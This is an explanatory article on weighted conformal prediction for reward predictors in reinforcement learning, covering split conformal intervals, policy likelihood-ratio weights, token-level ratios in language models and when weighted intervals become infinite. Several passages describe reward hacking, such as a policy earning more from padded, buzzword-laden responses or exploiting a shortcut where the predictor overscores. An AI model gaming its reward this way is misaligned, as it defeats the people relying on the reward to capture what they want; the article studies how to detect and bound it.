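# Weighted conformal prediction with policy likelihood ratios and the loss of effective sample size

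## Scoring unlabelled episodes when only a few have expert labels

Weighted conformal prediction is a statistical method for putting error intervals around a model's predictions when the new cases come from a different distribution than the cases with known answers. Reinforcement learning creates this difference because training changes the policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, to earn more reward. Each change alters which episodes, or complete sequences of states and actions, the policy tends to produce. When the reward is an expert's judgement, only a few episodes get a label, and a learned model called the reward predictor has to score the rest. An error interval is a range around the predicted score that should contain the score the expert would have given.

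Labels are few because they take a lot of human time. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark of reward models for agents that operate computers, required roughly 800 hours of human work for 1,019 recorded runs with reference labels, or about 47 minutes a run. Training a reward model takes around a hundred times as many runs.

### Learning from sparse expert rewards

The idea of using a predictor to fill in missing labels dates back to at least 2016, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* discussed it under the name semi-supervised reinforcement learning. In this setting, the agent sees its true reward on only some episodes, perhaps a random 10%, and should learn almost as quickly as if it saw the reward on all of them. According to the paper, ignoring the unlabelled episodes would probably work, but very slowly. One of its proposals was to train a model of the reward and use the model's estimates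 on the unlabelled episodes, "with some appropriate weighting or uncertainty estimate". It cited a study that had already tried a version of this with direct human feedback. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) described an algorithm that trains a policy on predicted reward while fitting the reward function to comparisons of short video clips, made by people who need not be experts.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model trained to write mathematical proofs, with a reward learned from expert scores. An existing model wrote candidate proofs for 17,503 competition problems, and mathematicians scored a random sample of the proofs. They gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to a fatally flawed one. A second model, the verifier, was trained to predict these scores. Its reward was 1 minus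 the absolute difference between its score and the expert's, provided that its answer had the right format. The verifier then supplied the reward for training a proof generator on proofs that no mathematician had read. Here each proof is an episode, the generator is the policy, and the verifier is the reward predictor.

As the generator improved, its proofs became harder for the verifier to judge, so the verifier needed new labels. Experts also took longer to label each proof because the errors were subtler. In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced the experts with an automated procedure that runs the verifier many times on each proof and then checks whether the reported faults are real. In their quality checks, the procedure agreed well with expert judgement.

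*MemReward* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measures the gain from scoring unlabelled episodes with a predictor instead of discarding them. It uses questions in mathematics, general knowledge and programming, with automatically checkable answers in place of expert grades. A small language model averaged 75.67% on ten benchmarks when it trained only on the 20% of its attempts that had true rewards, 77.02% when a predictor scored the other 80%, and 79.12% with true rewards throughout. For a model half that size, the three figures were 62.72%, 68.10% and 70.47%. The predictor thus closed about 40% of the gap between the first and last figures in the larger model and about 70% in the smaller. *MemReward* leaves expert-graded proofs, where labels cost far more, to future work.

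### Why a score needs an interval

The predictor in that experiment outputs a probability that an answer is correct, and the training procedure converts any probability above one half into a reward of 1. Answers at 0.51 and 0.99 therefore receive the same reward, which discards some of the predictor's information about reliability.

Dropping it does more harm when the predictor makes large mistakes. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, give an example with four responses to a request for a brief, practical tip. A concise, useful response gets a predicted reward of 8.0, while a long one padded with bold type and repeated buzzwords gets 20.0. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward, here 9.0, from each reward and divides by the group's spread. The useful response scores −0.15 and the padded one +1.66, so the next update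 makes padded responses more likely and brief, useful ones less likely. This is an instance of reward hacking, in which a policy raises its predicted reward without doing what people wanted. Pan and colleagues propose computing an interval for each predicted reward and giving less weight to responses with wide intervals.

*VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) puts intervals around the scores that vision-language models give when they act as judges. It distinguishes ranking from absolute scoring, because a judge may order responses well while its absolute scores are unreliable. Deciding whether an episode clears a fixed bar, such as whether a proof is acceptable, requires the absolute score and some idea of its error, even when the judge ranks well.

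### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction supplies such an interval without assuming that the errors follow a particular distribution. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) credits the framework to Vladimir Vovk and colleagues in the 1990s, and the fast version, split conformal prediction, to Papadopoulos and colleagues in 2002. For a reward predictor, split conformal prediction works as follows.

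1. Set aside n of the labelled episodes before training. These are the calibration episodes, and their only use is to measure the predictor's error.
2. Train the reward predictor on the other labelled episodes and freeze it.
3. Compute a nonconformity score for each calibration episode, a number that is large when the prediction fits the label badly. The simplest choice is the absolute error, Vᵢ = |Rᵢ − r̂ᵢ|, where Rᵢ is the expert's reward and r̂ᵢ the predicted one.
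4. Add one more score, equal to infinity, which makes n + 1 scores.
5. Choose a miscoverage level α, the allowed probability that the interval misses the true reward, and take the 1 − α quantile of the n + 1 scores. In practice this means sorting them and taking the k-th smallest, with k = (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up to a whole number. Call the result q.
6. For a test episode, an unlabelled one with predicted reward r̂, report the interval from r̂ − q to r̂ + q.

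Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and nine calibration episodes have errors of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.11, 0.12, 0.19 and 0.31. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so k = 0.9 × 10 = 9 and q is the ninth smallest error, 0.31. A test episode with a predicted reward of 0.60 gets the interval from 0.29 to 0.91.

The added infinity stands in for the error on the test episode, which nobody can compute, and is the worst value that error could have. Without it, the intervals are slightly too narrow. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, calculate the average coverage of the uncorrected method, and the shortfall is large when there are few labels. With ten calibration episodes, the uncorrected 90% quantile is the ninth smallest error, which gives an average coverage of 9/11, or 82%. The corrected rule uses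 the tenth smallest, which gives 10/11, or 91%.

The proof that the interval works requires one condition, exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the n + 1 episodes with their labels stays the same under any reordering. Independent draws from a single distribution satisfy it. Since the predictor is fixed and applies to every episode in the same way, exchangeable episodes have exchangeable errors. Let Vₙ₊₁ be the unknown error on the test episode, and assume for the moment that no two errors are equal. Then Vₙ₊₁ has probability 1/(n + 1) of taking each rank among the n + 1 errors, from smallest to largest.

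Suppose k is at most n, so that q is the k-th smallest calibration error. If Vₙ₊₁ is below q, at most k − 1 calibration errors are smaller than it, so its rank is at most k. If Vₙ₊₁ is above q, at least k calibration errors are smaller, so its rank is at least k + 1. The interval therefore contains the true reward exactly when the rank of Vₙ₊₁ is at most k, which has probability k/(n + 1). This probability is at least 1 − α, because k was rounded up, and less than 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). If k exceeds n, then q is infinite and the interval always contains the true reward. Ties, which are common when experts grade in steps of 0.5, can only raise the coverage, so the lower bound still holds.

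Coverage holds even when the predictor is poor, although its large calibration errors make the intervals wide. The argument does require that calibration episodes stay out of training, since a predictor usually fits the episodes it has trained on better than new ones. It also requires that nobody picks the calibration episodes for their difficulty. Such selection could easily happen with the automated labelling in DeepSeekMath-V2, which discards a proof or passes it to human experts when it cannot assign a label. Those expert labels would reflect the verifier's error on hard cases, which makes them useful for training but wrong for calibration.

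Using the absolute error as the score gives every test episode the same half-width q, so the interval's width does not show which predictions are reliable. Pan and colleagues address this by training the reward model to output a set of quantiles, so that the width varies from one response to the next. The intervals in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* vary by task, with a separate quantile for each group of tasks. Each group then needs its own calibration labels, which is difficult when there are few labels.

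### How many labels a finite interval needs

The interval is finite only if k is at most n. Because k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up, this means (1 − α)(n + 1) ≤ n, which rearranges to

1/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The left side is the added infinity's share of the n + 1 scores. If that share is larger than α, the 1 − α quantile is infinite and the interval includes every reward value. A 90% interval needs at least 9 calibration episodes, a 95% interval 19, and a 99% interval 99. At the labelling rate of *OSReward*, nine labels take about seven hours and nineteen take about fifteen, not counting the labels used to train the predictor.

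Meeting the minimum number of labels gives a finite interval, but hardly a narrow one. With nine to eighteen labels, the half-width is the largest calibration error, so one unlucky episode or careless grade can set the width of every interval. With nineteen, the half-width is the second largest error. Suppose proofs are graded 0, 0.5 or 1, and the largest error sets the half-width. If the verifier is off by 0.5 on a single calibration proof, the interval around a predicted score of 0.5 excludes no grade, and the interval around a predicted score of 1 excludes only 0.

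### Marginal and realised coverage

The probability in the proof, called marginal coverage, is an average over both test episodes and the calibration samples that the developer might have drawn. But the developer draws one calibration sample, computes one q and uses it for thousands of episodes. The share of those episodes whose intervals contain the true reward is the realised coverage, and it depends on which calibration sample was drawn. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that a marginal guarantee fixes the expected value of the realised coverage but does not ensure that the realised coverage will probably be close to 1 − α.

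With nine labels, the half-width is the largest calibration error, so realised coverage falls below 80% exactly when all nine errors are among the smallest 80% of the errors the predictor makes in general. If the episodes are independent, the probability of this is 0.8⁹, or 13%. More generally, if the half-width is the kth smallest of n calibration errors, realised coverage follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, provided the episodes are independent and the errors have no ties. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) works through the case of 30 labels, and the same formula gives the other two rows below.

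| Calibration episodes | Half-width of the 90% interval | Marginal coverage | Chance that realised coverage is below 85% | Chance that it is below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | largest error | 90.0% | 23% | 13% |
| 19 | second largest | 90.0% | 20% | 8% |
| 30 | third largest | 90.3% | 15% | 4% |

The marginal figures barely change from row to row, while the risk of a bad draw falls by two thirds. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues argue that with small samples the guarantee should apply to the single predictor in use, and they modify the procedure to provide this. Such a guarantee requires more labelled episodes. To be 90% sure that realised coverage is at least 90%, a developer who uses the largest error as the half-width needs 22 calibration episodes, because 0.9²² is the first power of 0.9 below 0.1.

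### When the policy changes

All of this assumes that the calibration episodes and the test episode come from the same source. The behaviour policy produced the labelled calibration episodes, and the current policy produces the episodes that now need scores. The two policies are the same at the start of training but differ after some updates, so the test episode is no longer exchangeable with the calibration episodes. The proof then fails because the test episode's error may not be equally likely to take every rank.

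A hypothetical example shows how far coverage can fall. Suppose the predictor's error is below 0.1 on ordinary episodes and above 0.3 on episodes in which the agent uses a certain shortcut, and the behaviour policy takes the shortcut in 5% of its episodes. With a large calibration sample, q is then below 0.1, and the intervals cover 90% of the behaviour policy's episodes, as intended. If the current policy takes the shortcut half the time, the same intervals miss all of those episodes and cover about 47% overall. This drop can't be detected from the calibration errors, because they haven't changed. Training also tends to push the policy in this direction, because the policy earns more reward wherever the predictor scores too high.

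Taufiq, Ton and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits*, call exchangeability crucial for the standard method and treat a change of policy as a distribution shift that needs correcting. Pan and colleagues make no such correction for their reward intervals. Their coverage theorem assumes that new responses are exchangeable with a calibration set drawn from the reward model's training distribution, but they want intervals because the policy keeps moving away from that distribution. The theorem therefore does not cover responses from a policy that has moved away, where doubt matters most, though the interval widths may still be a useful signal of that doubt.

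New labels would restore the guarantee, but each version of the policy that needs 90% intervals would require at least nine. The old labels can be reused instead if an expert would grade a given episode the same way whichever policy produced it. The change of policy is then a covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of episodes changes but the distribution of the label given the episode does not. Tibshirani and colleagues proved that conformal prediction keeps its marginal coverage under covariate shift if each calibration score is weighted in proportion to how much more likely its episode has become. For policies, this weight reduces to a ratio of action probabilities. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had already noted that reweighted estimates in general have very large or even infinite variance unless the two distributions are close.

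## Computing an episode's weight from the two policies

The weight that restores coverage is an input's probability under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. For an agent's episodes, both probabilities depend on how the environment responds to each action, which developers can rarely calculate. But if the input is the whole episode, the unknown environment probabilities cancel.

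### The whole episode as the input

The theorem of Tibshirani and colleagues applies only to covariate shift. Whether a change of policy is a covariate shift depends on what the developer treats as the input X paired with the label Y.

If X is only the episode's starting state, a better policy earns a higher reward from the same X. The distribution of Y given X therefore changes, so this is not a covariate shift. Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2023), in *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, face this harder problem because they want an interval before the policy has run. Their weight depends on the starting state and the total reward, and they have to learn it from data.

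A reward predictor scores finished episodes, so X can be the complete sequence of states and actions. A new version of a proof generator changes how often each proof appears but not the grade a given proof would get, so the change is a covariate shift.

### How the environment's probabilities cancel

Write τ for an episode of H steps, with states s₁ to s_H and actions a₁ to a_H. The environment draws the start state with probability p(s₁). At each step the policy picks an action with probability π(a|s), and the environment moves to the next state with probability p(s′|s,a). The probability of the whole episode under the current policy is the product of all these terms:

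P(τ) = p(s₁) × π(a₁|s₁) × p(s₂|s₁,a₁) × π(a₂|s₂) × p(s₃|s₂,a₂) × … × π(a_H|s_H)

Its probability under the behaviour policy, P_b(τ), has the same form, with π_b in place of π. The start-state term and the transition terms are the same in both products, so they drop out when we divide one by the other. Only the action probabilities remain:

w(τ) = π(a₁|s₁)/π_b(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂)/π_b(a₂|s₂) × … × π(a_H|s_H)/π_b(a_H|s_H)

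An episode's weight is its policy ratio, which is found by dividing each action's probability under the current policy by its probability under the behaviour policy and multiplying the results. An action raises the weight if it is more probable under the current policy than under the behaviour policy, and lowers it if it is less probable. Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, used such products to estimate, from episodes produced by one policy, how much reward another would earn.

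The same weights work for prediction errors. Since w(τ) × P_b(τ) = P(τ), the average of w(τ)f(τ) over the behaviour policy's episodes equals the average of f(τ) over the current policy's episodes. *Conditional Importance Sampling for Off-Policy Learning* (2019) points out that f can be any function of the episode. If f(τ) is the probability that the predictor's error on τ is at most c, then the weighted share of calibration errors up to c matches, on average, the share under the current policy, for every c.

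### A ten-step example

Take episodes of ten steps with two possible actions at each step. The behaviour policy picks each action with probability 0.5, whatever the state. The current policy picks the first action with probability 0.75 and the second with probability 0.25. Each first action multiplies the weight by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, and each second action multiplies it by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. An episode with k first actions therefore has weight

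w = 1.5^k × 0.5^(10−k).

| First actions in the episode | Weight | Share of the behaviour policy's episodes | Share of the current policy's episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0.001 to 0.08 | 37.7% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 0.24 | 24.6% | 5.8% |
| 6 | 0.71 | 20.5% | 14.6% |
| 7 | 2.1 | 11.7% | 25.0% |
| 8 | 6.4 | 4.4% | 28.2% |
| 9 | 19.2 | 1.0% | 18.8% |
| 10 | 57.7 | 0.1% | 5.6% |

Where the table gives a single weight, multiplying it by the behaviour policy's share gives the current policy's share, apart from rounding. The weights average 1 over the behaviour policy's episodes, as policy ratios do whenever the behaviour policy can produce every episode that the current policy can. But 83% of those episodes have weights below 1, and the largest weight is about 59,000 times the smallest.

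The gap between these two policies is modest by the standards of the literature. Precup and colleagues tested their methods on 100 randomly generated problems with two actions, where the policy of interest chose the first action 80% of the time. The behaviour policy chose evenly in one set of tests, as here, but in another it chose the first action only 20% of the time, so each use of that action multiplied the weight by 4.

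### What has to stay the same

The expert's standard must not have changed. The expert can be inconsistent, or even overlook subtle errors, as long as the chance of each grade for a given episode does not depend on which policy produced it or when. A new grader or a revised marking scheme would break this condition. So would combining mathematicians' grades with those of an automated procedure like the one in DeepSeekMath-V2, unless the two grade alike. To test for a change, the expert can regrade some old episodes mixed in with new ones, without knowing which are which. This takes expert time, and a small test proves little. Even if ten regrades all match, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level.

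The label must also depend only on what the episode records. A developer can ensure this by showing the expert only the record. If the expert sees more, an unrecorded fact causes a problem when it influences both the label and the choice of actions. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (Taufiq, 2024) gives the example of a patient's pre-existing conditions, which may affect both the treatment a doctor chooses and how well it works. The standard assumption that no such fact exists is called "no unmeasured confounding".

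In a hypothetical case, human operators produce the calibration episodes and take a certain action only when a warning light is off. The light is on in half of all episodes, but the log doesn't record it. The reward predictor makes large errors when someone takes the action with the light on. The current policy does not receive the light's state as input and always takes the action. Every calibration episode with a positive weight then has a small error, while half of the current policy's episodes have large ones, so the weighted 90% intervals cover only about 45% of episodes. This cannot happen if a software policy produces the calibration episodes and the log contains all of that policy's inputs.

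Finally, the environment must be the same, because otherwise its probabilities do not cancel. Training on new tasks changes the distribution of start states. If hard problems made up 20% of the tasks when the experts graded and make up 60% now, the weight of every episode on a hard problem must also be multiplied by 3, and the weight of every other episode by 0.5. Correcting for a change in transitions is harder. If a search engine returns different results this month, p(s′|s,a) has changed, usually by an unknown amount.

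The developer can check the environment without expert labels. This involves weighting a large set of the behaviour policy's unlabelled episodes, averaging a recorded quantity such as episode length, and comparing the result with the plain average over the current policy's episodes. In the ten-step example, the behaviour policy takes the first action 5 times per episode on average. Weighting raises this to 7.5, which is the current policy's average. A clear mismatch could come from a changed environment, wrongly recorded probabilities, or actions that the behaviour policy never took. The check does not test the expert's standard, and very unequal weights make it noisy.

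### When the behaviour policy could not have produced the episode

Weights can only rebalance the episodes that the behaviour policy produces, so the theorem of Tibshirani and colleagues requires absolute continuity. This means that any set of episodes with probability zero under the old distribution must also have probability zero under the new one. Precup and colleagues ensure this by requiring a "soft" behaviour policy, which gives every action in every state a probability above zero.

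If the behaviour policy never takes the shortcut on which the reward predictor makes large errors, no calibration episode contains it, so no choice of weights can account for those errors. If the current policy takes the shortcut in half of its episodes and the developer treats those episodes like any others, the 90% intervals cover about 45% of the current policy's episodes.

The developer can detect the problem by also computing a weight for each test episode. For a shortcut episode the calculation divides by zero, which makes the weight infinite, and the correct response is to report an infinite interval. Coverage then holds, because infinite intervals always contain the true reward, and for the other test episodes the weights are right up to a constant factor, which has no effect. However, the infinite intervals give no information about the rewards of the episodes on which the predictor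 is least reliable.

A very small probability satisfies the condition but helps little in practice. If the behaviour policy takes the shortcut once in 1,000 episodes, there is a 97% chance that none of 30 calibration episodes will include it. A test episode with the shortcut would weigh about 1,000 times as much as one without it.

A deterministic current policy, which always picks the same action in a given state, gives every other action probability zero, so a single differing action reduces a calibration episode's weight to zero. Suppose the current policy in the ten-step example always picked the first action. Only one in 1,024 of the behaviour policy's episodes would match it at every step, and that episode would have weight 1,024. With 30 calibration episodes, there is a 97% chance that every weight is zero, in which case the calibration labels contribute nothing. Absolute continuity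 still holds, since the behaviour policy can produce any episode that the current policy can.

Foffano and colleagues give |A|^H as the maximum weight when the behaviour policy picks evenly among |A| actions for H steps. With ten actions and forty steps, the maximum is 10^40. It is much lower when both policies are somewhat random. If the two policies prefer the same actions, but the behaviour policy picks at random 40% of the time and the current policy 15%, the paper's formula gives a maximum of about 1.35 per step, or 170,000 over forty steps.

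A deterministic behaviour policy is worse still, because it takes only one action in each state, and absolute continuity fails if the current policy can take any other. Calibration episodes should therefore come from a policy that chooses actions with some randomness, and the developer has to arrange this before the expert starts grading.

### From stored probabilities to weights

To weight a calibration episode, the developer needs the probability of every action in it under both policies. The behaviour policy's probabilities are easiest to save when it acts. To get the current policy's probabilities, the developer feeds it the recorded states and computes the probability of each recorded action, without running the environment again. The developer has to repeat this whenever the current policy changes. For a test episode, the current policy's probabilities are already in the log, but the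 developer needs a copy of the behaviour policy to compute its probabilities for the same actions. If nobody saved the behaviour policy or its probabilities, the developer can only estimate the policy from its episodes, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests.

Multiplying the probabilities directly fails for long episodes. If an episode has 1,100 actions with probability 0.5 each, the product is smaller than any positive number that a computer can store in the usual double-precision format. The computer rounds it to zero, and the ratio becomes zero divided by zero. The remedy is to add logarithms:

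log w(τ) = [log π(a₁|s₁) − log π_b(a₁|s₁)] + … + [log π(a_H|s_H) − log π_b(a_H|s_H)]

Before converting the log-weights back to weights, the developer can subtract the largest log-weight from all of them, including the test episode's. The largest weight is then 1, so none can overflow.

The subtraction multiplies every weight by the same constant, which doesn't change the intervals because the weighted quantile uses each weight only as a share of the total. Tibshirani and colleagues note that the ratio of the two distributions may therefore contain an unknown constant factor. In the ten-step example, multiplying every weight by 1,024 turns 1.5^k × 0.5^(10−k) into 3^k. A factor that varies between episodes does not cancel, so if episodes had different lengths, dropping a factor of 0.5 for every step would give the longer ones too much weight.

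### Responses from language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye et al., 2026) describes this as a decision process. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the state and action together determine the next state. The probability of a response is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it, and the policy ratio is the product of the token ratios. The token that ends the response also counts as an action. Text returned by a tool, such as a search engine, is excluded from the product because it comes from the environment.

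A product of fewer ratios is valid for some other purposes. Zhang and colleagues weight each token's contribution to a training update by the product of the ratios up to that token, and prove that this introduces no bias. Precup and colleagues had earlier used a similar method for rewards that arrive during an episode. An expert's score for the finished response may depend on any token, so the score's weight must generally include all the ratios.

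The stored probabilities must be those from which the program drew the tokens. Many programs can restrict sampling to the most probable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. *Stale but Stable* (2026) notes that tokens outside the set then have probability zero under the behaviour policy, so absolute continuity can fail. Its experiments avoid this problem by turning the restriction off. Restricting the current policy to the same sets is an alternative, but it would change the policy whose episodes need scores.

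The logged probabilities may not account for the restriction. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) report in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* that vLLM, a program for running language models, returns the probabilities from before the restriction by default. The true probabilities are higher because sampling divides all the probability among the kept tokens. In one of their experiments, the kept tokens held 99% of the probability on average. At that rate, the log understates the probability of a 1,000-token response by a factor of about 23,000. This factor depends on the response and its length, so it does not cancel. Most of the 19 training programs in their survey sample without restriction by default, but ROLL uses top-k 50 and top-p 0.7.

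Another error comes from using separate programs to generate text and to train the model. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two programs can give the same token different probabilities even when they load the same parameters. The paper's correction uses the probability recorded when the model sampled the token. An episode's weight needs that recorded probability too, and the current policy's probabilities should also come from the program that generates its episodes. Small discrepancies add up over a response. An error of 0.001 in each token's log-probability, always in the same direction, makes the weight of a 2,000-token response wrong by a factor of 7.4.

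### Why a length-normalised ratio is not a valid weight

Some training methods replace the policy ratio of a response with its |y|-th root, where |y| is the number of tokens. This root is the geometric mean of the token ratios. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* to train the Qwen language models, and *Glasseek* (2026) still uses it for search agents. Zheng and colleagues chose it because a few tokens can make the full ratio fluctuate widely, and because it puts responses of different lengths on one scale. Stability and a common scale would also be useful in a weight, and a developer may already have these ratios in the training logs.

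But they do not correct for the change of policy. In the ten-step example, taking the tenth root changes the weights of episodes with five, eight and ten picks of the first action from 0.24, 6.4 and 57.7 to 0.87, 1.20 and 1.50. Weighting the behaviour policy's episodes by these numbers gives the episode distribution of a policy that picks the first action with probability 0.53. The current policy picks it with probability 0.75, so the calibration errors would still describe a policy close to the behaviour policy.

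Zhang and colleagues also point out this bias, which a training method can tolerate if the updates still improve the model. Zheng and colleagues report more stable training with the normalised ratio than with separate token ratios. The coverage proof, however, requires weights proportional to the true policy ratio, which can be large even when the normalised ratio is near 1. Zheng and colleagues set the upper clipping limit at 1.0004 in their experiments. At that limit, the policy ratio is 1.5 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 55 for one of 10,000 tokens.

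## Building the weighted interval and seeing when it is infinite

Once the calibration episodes and the test episode have weights, only one step of split conformal prediction changes. The ordinary method gives each of the n + 1 scores, including the added infinity, an equal share of 1/(n + 1). Tibshirani and colleagues instead give each score a share proportional to its episode's weight. The added infinity gets the test episode's share, which can be far larger than 1/(n + 1).

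### The algorithm

V₁ to Vₙ are the calibration errors, w₁ to wₙ are the calibration weights, and w_test is the weight of the test episode, whose predicted reward is r̂.

1. Add up the calibration weights to get S = w₁ + … + wₙ.
2. Give each calibration error Vᵢ the share wᵢ/(S + w_test).
3. Give infinity the remaining share, w_test/(S + w_test). This share is the mass at infinity.
4. Find the smallest error q such that the calibration episodes with errors up to q hold at least 1 − α of the total. If no error is large enough, q is infinite.
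5. Report the interval from r̂ − q to r̂ + q.

With equal weights every share is 1/(n + 1), and the algorithm becomes the ordinary one.

Because the shares depend on w_test, q can differ between test episodes. *Improving the Sensitivity of Gravitational Wave Detection with Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that the program must recompute the quantile for every new case. Multiplying the condition in step 4 by S + w_test shows that the calibration episodes with errors up to q must have a combined weight of at least (1 − α)(S + w_test). Recomputing q is quick because the developer can sort the errors once, keep a running total of their weights, and then find the first error at which the total reaches this threshold for each test episode. A test episode with a larger weight has a higher threshold, so its q is at least as large as that of an episode with a smaller weight.

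Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on airfoil noise measurements. They resampled the test data to change its distribution by a known ratio, and repeated the experiment on 5,000 random splits. Ordinary 90% intervals covered 82.2% of the resampled test points on average, and weighted intervals covered 90.8%.

### Why the weights restore coverage

In the ordinary proof, the test error is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 errors. A change of policy makes some ranks more likely than others, but the weights give the new probabilities.

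Imagine that someone shuffles the n calibration episodes together with the test episode, all with their expert labels, and hides which one is the test episode. Call the shuffled episodes z₁ to zₙ₊₁. If zᵢ is the test episode, the current policy produced it and the behaviour policy produced all the others. The probability of this is proportional to

P(zᵢ) × (the product of P_b(zⱼ) over every j other than i).

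Here P and P_b are the probabilities of an episode and its label together. The probability of the label given the episode is the same in both, because the change of policy is a covariate shift. The ratio of P to P_b is therefore still the policy ratio, and P(zᵢ) = w(zᵢ) × P_b(zᵢ). Substituting this gives

w(zᵢ) × P_b(z₁) × P_b(z₂) × … × P_b(zₙ₊₁).

Only the first factor depends on i, so the chance that zᵢ is the test episode is w(zᵢ) divided by the sum of all n + 1 weights. In the ten-step example, an episode with eight first actions has weight 6.4 and one with five has weight 0.24, so the episode with eight is 27 times as likely to be the test episode.

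Tibshirani and colleagues call the underlying property weighted exchangeability. It means that the joint probability of the episodes factors into one weight function for each episode and a term that does not depend on the episodes' order.

Given the shuffled set, the test error is a random draw from the n + 1 errors, where each error's probability is its episode's share of the total weight. A random draw falls at or below the 1 − α quantile of its own distribution with probability at least 1 − α. This holds for every shuffled set, so it also holds on average over them.

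The quantile in this argument uses the test episode's true error, which is unknown, so the algorithm replaces it with infinity. Moving the test episode's weight to a larger value cannot lower the quantile, so coverage stays at 1 − α or more. The substitution does not add coverage either, because if the true error is already above the quantile, replacing it with infinity leaves the quantile unchanged and the interval still misses the true value.

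Weighted intervals can cover much more than 1 − α. When no scores are tied, the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals exceeds 1 − α by less than 1/(n + 1). Tibshirani and colleagues found no comparable limit for weighted intervals without further conditions on the weights, because the excess depends on the largest share of the total weight on any one point, which can be close to 1.

### The rule for an infinite interval

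Together the calibration episodes hold S/(S + w_test) of the total weight. If this is below 1 − α, even the largest calibration error is not enough for step 4, and q is infinite. Ying, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Informativeness of Weighted Conformal Prediction*, state the condition in terms of the test episode's share. The interval is infinite exactly when

w_test/(S + w_test) > α,

which rearranges to

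w_test > S × α/(1 − α).

For a 90% interval, the factor α/(1 − α) is one ninth, so the interval is infinite when the test episode's weight is more than one ninth of the calibration episodes' total weight. The limit is one quarter for an 80% interval and one nineteenth for a 95% interval. With equal weights, the rule reduces to the earlier minimum of nine labels for a 90% interval.

Whether an interval is infinite does not depend on the calibration errors, so a predictor that is never wrong gets infinite intervals for the same test episodes as one that guesses at random. The weights depend only on the two policies' action probabilities, so a developer can find out which intervals will be infinite before the expert grades any calibration episodes.

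An experiment in Pournaderi (2026), *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift*, comes close to isolating this effect. It used 500 calibration points with 40 input variables and shifted the average input by 2.5 standard deviations in a random direction. The shift hardly affected the prediction errors, and unweighted intervals still covered 90.1% of the test points, but weighted intervals were infinite for 38.2% of them. In a companion experiment, the shift increased the errors and unweighted coverage fell to 64.1%, but the proportion of weighted intervals that were infinite was almost the same, at 37.8%.

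Ying and colleagues ran simulations with 10, 50 and 100 calibration points and gradually moved the calibration distribution away from the test distribution. Coverage stayed above 90%, but more and more of the intervals were infinite. They recommend looking at how often the intervals are finite and how often the finite ones contain the true value, instead of overall coverage.

### Twenty labelled episodes

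In the earlier ten-step example, the current policy has raised the probability of the first action from 0.5 to 0.75. Suppose an expert has graded 20 calibration episodes. The numbers of first actions in the table below are close to what the behaviour policy produces on average, and the prediction errors are invented.

| First actions | Episodes | Weight of each | Share of each when the test episode has 6 first actions | Prediction errors |
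|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.009 | 0.05% | 0.03 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.026 | 0.2% | 0.05, 0.10 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.079 | 0.5% | 0.02, 0.07, 0.09, 0.19 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.24 | 1.5% | 0.01, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.11, 0.15 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.71 | 4.4% | 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.13 |
| 7 | 2 | 2.14 | 13.3% | 0.07, 0.12 |
| 8 | 1 | 6.41 | 39.9% | 0.34 |

The 20 weights sum to 15.3, so a 90% interval is infinite when the test episode's weight exceeds 15.3/9, or 1.70. A test episode that takes the first action six times has a weight of 0.71 and gets a finite interval, but one that takes it seven times has a weight of 2.14 and gets an infinite interval, as does any that takes it more often. The current policy takes the first action seven or more times in 78% of its episodes, so 78% of the intervals are infinite. Without a change of policy, 20 labels would be more than twice the nine needed for a finite 90% interval.

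Lowering the coverage level reduces the share of infinite intervals only gradually. At 80% coverage, the cut-off rises to 3.8 and 53% of the intervals are infinite. At 50%, it rises to 15.3 and 24% are still infinite.

### How one episode can set the width

The next example is a test episode with six first actions and a predicted reward of 0.60. The easiest way to find q by hand is to add up the shares from the largest error down, starting with infinity, and stop at the first error that takes the total above 10%. Infinity has a share of 4.4%. The largest calibration error, 0.34, belongs to the episode with eight first actions, whose share of 39.9% brings the total to 44.4%. So q is 0.34, and the interval runs from 0.26 to 0.94.

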